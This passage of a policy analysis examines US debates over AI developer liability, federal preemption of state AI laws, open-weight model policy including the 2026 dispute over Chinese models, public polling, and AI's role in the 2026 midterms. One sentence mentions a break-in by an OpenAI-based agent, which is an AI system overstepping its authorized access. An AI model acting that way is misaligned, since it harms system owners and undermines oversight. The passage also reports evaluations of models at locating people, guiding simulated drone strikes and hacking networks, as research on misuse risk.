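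Republican leaders tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill in late 2025, but Congress left it out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law or stop a negligence suit. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while letting states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection.

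Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It also contained federal rules, including safety frameworks for the largest developers and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

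In the draft, "development" included deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. A state statute on liability for careless safety tests might therefore have been invalid, even though ordinary negligence law could cover the same tests. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state law.

In July, the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill as aimed at frontier-model laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. A liability statute doesn't fit any of those categories, so it would probably survive, although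 a developer might argue that the threat of damages amounts to a new safety duty.

By September, senators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models. The senators had published no text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which drew on a Reuters report. A duty of care could help injured people if they could sue over it, but the bill could instead leave enforcement entirely to the government. The talks stalled at the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

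| Proposal | State laws it would override | Effect on liability under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | Ordinary negligence suits survive, but states cannot enforce special liability rules for AI |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None unless a court strikes down a state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | "Cumbersome" AI laws, if Congress agrees | General laws on fraud and consumer protection survive |
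| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Ordinary suits survive, but special rules on training or testing are at risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Ordinary suits survive, and special liability rules probably do too |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no text published | Unknown |

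### Polls for and against preemption

The child-safety group Common Sense Media campaigned against the moratorium and polled 1,022 voters about it with Echelon Insights. Fifty-nine percent opposed putting it in the budget bill, as did 50 percent of Republicans, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Six months later, Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters for the technology trade association TechNet. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 69 percent agreed that a single national standard for AI development was important. Demand Progress, which opposed preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters that same week, and 52 percent said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws (Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025)).

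These results may look contradictory, but the questions were different.

| Poll | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| TechNet, November 2025 | A single national standard is important so that companies have clear rules and the US stays competitive | 69% agreed, 12% disagreed, 19% had no opinion |
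| TechNet, November 2025 | One national development policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% allowed, 35% not allowed, 12% not sure |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | A national minimum that states can add to, or a single standard that they cannot | 53% minimum, 34% single standard, 13% not sure |

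Someone who wants a national standard, but thinks states should protect their residents until Congress passes one, would agree with TechNet's statement and oppose the moratorium, which contained no national standard. That person might also want states to be able to add to the standard later, an option that neither of TechNet's questions in the table offers.

Many of TechNet's own respondents wanted a single national policy and also thought national standards could leave room for state action. Seventy-one percent chose a single national policy. Seventy percent agreed that national standards would be essential for companies operating in several states and could still leave each state free to deal with its own residents' concerns. At least 41 percent must therefore have given both answers. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate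 AI.

The main disagreement is over whether states may go further than the national rules. When Demand Progress asked about this directly, respondents preferred to let states add rules by 53 to 34 percent, though Republicans leaned the other way by 46 to 38 percent. Only 1,529 of the original 2,257 respondents answered the question. The toplines do not explain the drop, but if people quit the long survey early, those who remained might not be typical. They had also just read several questions describing preemption as a fight between Republicans and Democrats, which could have widened the gap between the parties' answers.

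TechNet worded its survey more heavily in favor of its own side. It asked people whether they agreed with statements linking a national standard to clear rules, startups and competition with China. It also asked them to choose between national and state policy, once partway through the survey and again near the end. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent after they had read mostly arguments for it.

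TechNet also misstates the question behind one of its published findings. It reports that 68 percent thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a city to set.

Common Sense Media also used loaded wording. Eighty-one percent of its respondents agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines" for a decade, but only 59 percent opposed the moratorium when asked about it more directly. Another question included an argument against preemption, that it could weaken protections for children.

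The result was less decisive when YouGov (2026) asked a short question without arguments. In its survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026, 40 percent opposed the federal government blocking state AI laws, 31 percent supported it and 30 percent were not sure. YouGov did not mention a national standard, and none of these results shows whether people would accept federal preemption that limited their right to sue.

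### Why the Senate removed the moratorium

Public opinion may have helped defeat the moratorium, but there is no good evidence that polls changed senators' votes. Eichen and colleagues, who are political scientists, polled Americans that April and found that 58 percent wanted strict regulation of AI. They argue that the vote matched public opinion but make no claim about what motivated senators.

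The pressure from organized opponents is easier to document. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium. They had an interest in keeping their states' powers, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss Republican governors as partisan critics. Common Sense Media also led a coalition of 77 organizations against it. The group's poll gave senators reason to think they could safely oppose the moratorium, but the campaign had begun before the poll came out.

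Some senators had reasons other than public opinion for voting to remove the moratorium. Blackburn's state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, its main supporter, with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She then abandoned the deal, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, so fewer senators had firmly opposed it than the 99–1 result suggests. Senators could also remove it and still vote for the rest of Trump's budget bill, so following public opinion required little sacrifice.

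Voters may have had some indirect influence, since governors and state legislators also face elections. Later proposals pair preemption with federal safety rules, which is closer to what the polls favor. But their sponsors would probably have had to offer such rules anyway, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and therefore need Democratic support.

### The European Union's two directives

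The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU did adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, the no-fault law described earlier. An injured person must still show a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and lost data. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it does not cover purely financial losses.

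The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects the publisher but not companies that sell products containing the software. For example, a volunteer might publish a free model that a company builds into a diagnostic tool and sells. If a fault in the model injures a patient, the company could be liable but the volunteer would not be. An AI company that publishes weights as part of its business could not count on the exemption.

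The Commission held a public consultation before proposing the two directives and cited the responses in support of its plans. But people and organizations chose whether to take part, so the responses don't show what Europeans in general thought.

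## Government policy on open models compared with the polls

In a September 2023 poll, American voters opposed open sourcing powerful AI models by 47 to 23 percent. The US government decided in 2024 not to restrict such open models, and in 2025 began to encourage them. In 2026, some officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Companies arguing for and against those limits wrote about competition and security, and neither side cited a poll.

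### From monitoring to encouragement

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics, civil society groups and others about models whose weights anyone can obtain, and then to recommend a policy. The order did not stop anyone from publishing weights. The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), compares three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness.

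NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It looked for marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. An open model that repeats attack instructions already easy to find online adds little marginal risk, while one that could guide a beginner through the difficult steps would add much more.

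Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict some models if their risks outweighed their benefits. It would track, among other things, how far open models lagged behind closed ones, because a closed model's abilities today are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. But NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model, when it would be too late to restrict that model.

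In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The same month, AIPI found that 63 percent of respondents wanted a ban on exporting powerful models to adversaries, so the rule matched public opinion only for closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

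President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order, and his administration went further than NTIA. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the decision to publish weights with the developer but calls for a "supportive environment" for open models. The administration cited benefits to start-ups and to organizations with sensitive data, and hoped that American open models would become a global standard. The plan proposes easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and assigns NTIA to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

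### Who answered NTIA's request for comments

Before writing its 2024 report, NTIA invited public comments and counted 332 responses. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, removed duplicates and counted 326. Individuals wrote 241 of them (74 percent), companies 30, research groups 25, non-profits 17, trade associations 9 and others 4. A third of the individuals gave no name.

Most commenters supported open models, though many also described risks. Engine, a group that promotes start-ups, wanted rules to depend on how people use a model rather than on whether it is open. OpenAI thought open and closed models could safely coexist. But it said that keeping some of its models closed had let it reduce risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

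Unlike a pollster, NTIA heard only from people who knew about the request and cared enough to write. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, announced the consultation in a speech to one Washington policy group and promoted it at another six days before the deadline. Aaronson found that most commenters had a direct stake in the subject, for example as engineers or artists, and that very few took part simply as consumers. Most people answered only one or two of NTIA's 52 questions. The comments therefore provide almost no evidence of how many Americans favored open models.

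AIPI's 2023 poll reached a more representative group. Its press release doesn't explain "open source", but the full question, which Aaronson reprints, did. It told respondents that the models' code is public, so anyone can use and alter them. It also said that supporters want to keep AI's power from being concentrated in a few organizations, while opponents fear biological weapons and propaganda. Voters' opposition is more meaningful because they had read this outline of the dispute. However, the question refers to code instead of weights, and doesn't mention that a developer can't take back a model after releasing it.

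A single commenter can give officials evidence or an argument they had missed, and Biden's order asked for this kind of advice rather than a measure of public opinion. NTIA wrote that it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and meetings with outside experts. Aaronson nonetheless calls the exchange "dysfunctional" because NTIA did not summarize the comments or explain how they had affected its recommendations. NTIA staff agreed to discuss the process with her and then canceled.

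Both accounts may be accurate, since an agency can use advice without showing how. In the speech just before the deadline, Davidson said NTIA had already learned to focus on marginal risk and to treat openness as a matter of degree. Both ideas are prominent in the final report, which suggests the comments had some influence. But if Aaronson is right that the report gives no details of the public response, readers would not learn from it that most commenters favored open models.

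The White House received more than 10,000 comments before it published the 2025 Action Plan. These commenters were also self-selected, so their larger number doesn't make the comments a better guide to public opinion.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

By 2026, the most capable open models came from China. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, set off an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using them. Such a ban would limit which models businesses could run, but not what American developers could publish. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of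 distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

Technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version, dated July 24, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. A later version had more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

In the letter, which does not mention China, the signatories make the usual points about competition and control of data. They also argue that open models let hospitals, farms and small businesses use AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They concede that developers cannot control released weights, but they oppose a ban because people defending computer systems need models about as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few closed models, a breach or fault in one could do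 widespread damage. They want the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions".

A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He considered it a more serious threat that an authoritarian government might secretly train a more powerful model. He wanted to end sales of advanced chips to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

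Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei cites biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a vaccine takes years. The signatories cite computer security, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Each side could be right about its example, which is a reason to test models for particular dangers. But mandatory testing could restrict open release, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and a strict tester would have to judge the model without them.

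Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and several other signatories rent out computers to run them on. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

In September, Anthropic published evidence for its concern about misuse. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares the company's Claude models with Chinese open models, mainly Kimi K3. The tasks included finding people from their photos and posts, and writing software to steer a simulated drone into a car.

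| Test | Kimi K3 | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) error in locating a photo | 385 km | 37 km |
| Photos located to within 1 km | 17% | 24% |
| Typical error in locating a person's home from a week of posts | 26 km | 20 km |
| Simulated drone strikes on a parked, brightly colored car | 15% | 80% |
| Simulated drone strikes across all nine settings | 1.6% | 20% |

Anthropic concluded that the Chinese models were behind the frontier but showed "concerning ability" at finding targets and improving weapons. The evidence is stronger for finding targets. Kimi K3 came close to Claude at locating homes, and its typical error on photos, 26 km, fell between those of expert and casual players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations. An error of that size is too large to identify a particular house, but a hostile government could use the estimate to choose which city to search.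 Kimi K3's drone software missed almost every time, even in simulations.

Anthropic designed the tests, and its best models did better than Kimi K3 on all of them. Its case for caution therefore depends on who can control a model as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic can block a customer who uses Claude to hunt for protesters, but Moonshot can't block someone who uses a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to do it.

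Government institutes also test open models, which is part of the monitoring NTIA recommended. In 2026, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 better at exploiting software flaws than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at that task as of June. Leading American models were still far ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

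In December, AISI found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated corporate networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but anyone can download the Kimi model, which refused none of AISI's tasks. NTIA wanted the government to watch for this kind of change, although a test of hacking doesn't show that the two models are equal in other ways.

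Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply appeals to public opinion. The signatories could have cited polls showing Americans' distrust of large technology companies, and Amodei could have cited AIPI's June poll, in which 71 percent supported mandatory testing before release. Amodei describes testing as close to a consensus, but gives the Trump administration and the AI industry as examples.

### The European Union and China

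The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts open models from some requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer can skip these documents if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture under a free and open-source license. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the model or, under the European Commission's guidelines, if the license forbids commercial use.

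The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU's approach, which is lenient toward ordinary open models and stricter with the most powerful ones, is closer than the Action Plan to what AIPI's respondents seemed to want, although AIPI surveyed Americans and asked only about "powerful" models.

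China's government supports open-source AI, and its companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, but if they publish a model, foreign hosting companies can run it on their own computers and help it spread, an expert explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chinese opinion is mixed, though. After Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in by an OpenAI-based agent, some commentators contrasted the model with dangerous American AI, while others were more worried about the threats such capable models pose, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

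### Why American policy differs from the polls

The best-supported explanation is that economic and strategic arguments mattered more to officials than public opinion did. NTIA warned that restrictions could slow research and drive investment abroad, and the Action Plan presented open models as a way to extend American influence. Officials may also have had reasons they didn't publish, such as pressure from companies or donors.

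The limits of national law explain the situation in 2026 better than they explain the decision in 2024. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the risks would persist if other countries allowed publication. But the developers it listed as having published weights were American or European, and none was Chinese, so a law covering American companies would have affected many of the leading open models. In 2026, such a law would not affect Kimi K3, and a ban on business use would not remove the copies that criminals already have. American law could still stop American developers from publishing models more dangerous than those already available.

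There is good evidence that few people know much about open release, but only weak evidence that this affected policy. Thirty percent of voters had no view on open sourcing in 2023, even after reading a definition and arguments from both sides. Low awareness probably made it easier for officials to ignore the public, but there is no evidence that any official considered AIPI's result and dismissed it as uninformed.

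The disagreement between policy and the polls may also be smaller than it looks. AIPI asked whether "we" should open-source powerful models. A voter might say no because publishing them seems unwise, without wanting the government to forbid it. The same voter could accept NTIA's conclusion that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict the models of 2024. The Action Plan is harder to reconcile with the poll because it promotes open models without distinguishing ordinary ones from the most powerful. Mandatory safety tests would bring policy closer to what voters have told AIPI they want, even if officials adopted them for other reasons.

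## Why majority support often does not become law

Popular policies are more likely than unpopular ones to become law in the United States, but even very popular policies often fail. Political scientists have found that legislators follow the public more closely on subjects voters care about, and that organized groups can stop a proposal most people like. Until recently, hardly any voters chose a candidate because of AI. AI became a common campaign subject in the November 2026 midterm elections, though it seldom decided how people voted.

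### How often state law matches the majority

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law in all 50 states. They used national surveys to estimate each state's support for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, health care and education. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

Opinion still mattered, because a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it. Suppose 55 percent of people in one state and 75 percent in another want a policy, and legislators adopt it only when support exceeds 70 percent. The state with more support gets the policy, but the other goes without one that most of its residents want.

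Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion more often on subjects that got a lot of public attention, and in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures. California, New York and Illinois have such legislatures, and all three have passed laws on frontier models. California's law only partly matches majority opinion, because it includes safety rules but not liability for catastrophic harm, and most Californians supported both.

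### Affluent citizens and organized groups

The best-known evidence that ordinary people have little influence on policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and those at the 90th percentile of income, and scored the balance of support and opposition among major interest groups.

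Gilens and Page put support among affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups into one statistical model. Going from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised the estimated chance of a policy change by 76 percentage points. The increase was 56 points for interest groups and 3 points for people with middle incomes, and the 3-point increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

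Other political scientists dispute what this shows. Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original model would understate the influence of average citizens even if it were substantial. The model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

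When about 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time, a result that doesn't depend on the statistical model. American bills have to get through committees, two chambers and a president or governor, and opponents can block them at any of these stages.

On AI liability, the dispute about income matters less, because The Argument found that richer and poorer respondents gave much the same answers. Interest groups matter more. Much of the technology industry opposed SB 1047, which failed, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which passed. But two bills can't establish a pattern, and SB 315 also required less of developers than SB 1047.

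### How much voters care about AI

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of 30 studies, found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of cases, and that the effect was stronger on salient issues, meaning those that matter more to voters when they judge politicians. A legislator who defies the majority on a salient issue may lose votes, while lobbyists may be the only people who notice on an obscure one. Burstein later warned that such reviews probably overstate the public's influence, because researchers mostly study issues that pollsters ask about, and pollsters favor issues people already care about.

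People can want AI regulation without making it a priority. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October 2026, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). Fifty-four percent of voters thought Congress wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

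But few voters named AI as their main concern. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults about the most important problem facing the country, and 22 percent chose the economy, unemployment and jobs. The published results have no category for AI. By late October, 3 percent of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll picked AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*, in the newsletter Transformer).

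Two polls of people who had voted seem to disagree about how much AI influenced their votes. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor.

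| Poll in 2026 | What voters said about | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August | Most important problem, all adults | No AI category in the results |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5%, including data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, the lowest option |
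| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centers affected their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

The exit poll let voters call any number of issues major factors, while the other polls reported a single main concern. A person who voted mostly because of grocery prices could call AI a major factor and still not choose it in Cygnal's poll. NBC also combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of their electricity use. The headline of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) is based on exit polls, so the article is better evidence that voters cared about data centers than that AI decided the result.

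The polls also measure poorly how much more important AI has become to voters. The 3 percent in October can't be compared with August, because AI had no category of its own then. But Hashim and colleagues note that AI affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, AI ranked above education, and in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, it ranked above crime and gun policy.

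A small group of committed voters can also matter in a close race. Gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, as Hashim and colleagues point out, but enough people vote on them alone to swing elections. There is no sign yet of a similar group that votes on developer liability or open weights. None of the polls in the table asked about either issue.

### What campaigns talked about

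Candidates talked about AI far more than its rank among voters' concerns would suggest. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. Some Republicans ran similar advertisements, including Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who featured his lawsuit against OpenAI.

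Hashim and colleagues treat this spending as a sign that campaigns believed AI moved votes. That is reasonable, since campaigns test their messages and don't like to waste money. But a campaign might also use AI as a new example of something voters already disliked, such as high bills or corruption. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told Mills's colleagues at a Newsweek event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster than they could control.

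Data centers gave voters something specific to reject. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures on data centers, of which the side favoring restrictions won 46. (Mills and Gage give 40 of 41, presumably because they counted the measures differently.) That side averaged 76 percent of the vote when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent when it didn't. Lundry concluded that the election was about affordability and that data centers were a visible part of that issue.

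A vote against a data center doesn't show what the voter thinks about liability. They could oppose it because of noise or water use and have no view on who should pay when a chatbot misdiagnoses a patient.

### What the campaign groups spent

Much of the money came through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to Gage: $27.9 million by groups wanting lighter regulation and $44.4 million by groups wanting stronger safety rules or less corporate power. The AI groups' total is under a third of the $250 million that crypto and AI super PACs spent together, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

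The AI industry backed both sides. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, the main network for lighter regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, the main network for safety rules.

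Leading the Future did badly. It lost its largest general-election bet, on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage counts two more competitive losses, in House races in Montana and North Carolina, and says the network's other wins came mostly in safe seats. Another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), however, calls South Carolina the network's only competitive race.

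The results for Public First suggest that party mattered more than AI money. Four Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is headed to the US House. Of the five Republicans Gage lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been correct for eight of these nine candidates.

Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had an even better record. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, though this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the national swing against Republicans that year.

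Overall win rates can also mislead because they include easy races. White found that the crypto industry's main network won all 74 races in which it backed a likely winner but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Groups use the easy victories to look powerful, and legislators who fear these groups may change their votes without the groups having to spend anything. If these defeats make Leading the Future less frightening, as Hashim expects, its spending will have moved policy in the opposite direction from what its donors wanted.

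### The November 2026 midterms

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, put Democrats ahead of Republicans by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. The firm said AI had become a prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on it, mainly over job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. It expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

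Journalists disagreed about how much AI affected the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories. Hashim judged that, outside some local races and ballot measures, AI did not seem to have decided people's votes. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, because Democrats won almost everywhere, including where AI was a minor subject, and voters had more obvious reasons to turn against Republicans. In the August poll by Ipsos, 65 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance and 33 percent approved.

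AI may still have helped some candidates as an issue. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But showing that those positions won votes would require comparing these candidates with similar Democrats in similar states who didn't hold them.

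An election can change AI policy even if few people voted because of AI. Hashim thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, with tougher safety standards, mandatory testing and perhaps strict liability for developers. But with 55 senators, Democrats would still need five Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans if every member votes.

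Democrats also don't agree on what to pass. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) observed in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of several AI bills, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Politicians often claim a mandate for what they already wanted to do, and the polls above don't show a mandate for any particular bill.

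Companies may face some pressure even without new laws. WilmerHale expects subpoenas and hearings about how companies test and monitor their models, and closer scrutiny of businesses that host Chinese open-weight models. It also advises companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general, who can sue under existing law.

### What policymakers think

Policymakers' resistance to regulation doesn't seem to come from disagreeing with the public about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release (524 respondents), and again in 2023 (504 respondents).

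| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

When asked about specific policies, 72 percent of local officials supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The policies summarized in the paper do not include developer liability or limits on open release. Fifty-two percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Local officials don't vote on state or federal bills, so their views are only a rough guide to those of the legislators who do.

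Legislators who favor regulation may still misjudge what their voters want. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates to estimate support in their districts for policies such as background checks for gun buyers. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), they reported that politicians of both parties thought their voters were much more conservative than those voters actually were, and that Republicans were further off. One likely reason is that conservative citizens contacted politicians more often.

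If the same bias applies to AI, legislators underestimate support for regulation. It may not apply, because AI doesn't divide voters along the usual lines. None of the surveys described above measured how well legislators can guess their voters' views on AI. But most of those who contact legislators about AI bills are companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, so legislators may have a poor idea of what everyone else wants.

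Publishing a poll doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free access to data on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards, according to *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021).

### One principle, many bills

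Even a legislator who knows the polls and wants to follow them has a lot of freedom, because a legislator who agrees that AI companies "should be liable" could vote for any of the rules below.

| Rule | Patient misdiagnosed by a health chatbot | Victims of a catastrophe caused by a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | Must prove carelessness | Must prove carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act | Could prove carelessness or a dangerous defect | Could prove carelessness or a dangerous defect |
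| California SB 1047 | No new rights | No new rights, but the state could seek damages |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No new rights | No damages unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |

A senator who supported SB 3444 could have told voters, accurately, that reckless developers would still have to pay. A senator who opposed every bill could have pointed out that injured people can already sue. Voters who want companies to pay for harm would probably object to SB 3444's liability shield if someone explained it, but most would never hear about these exceptions to liability.

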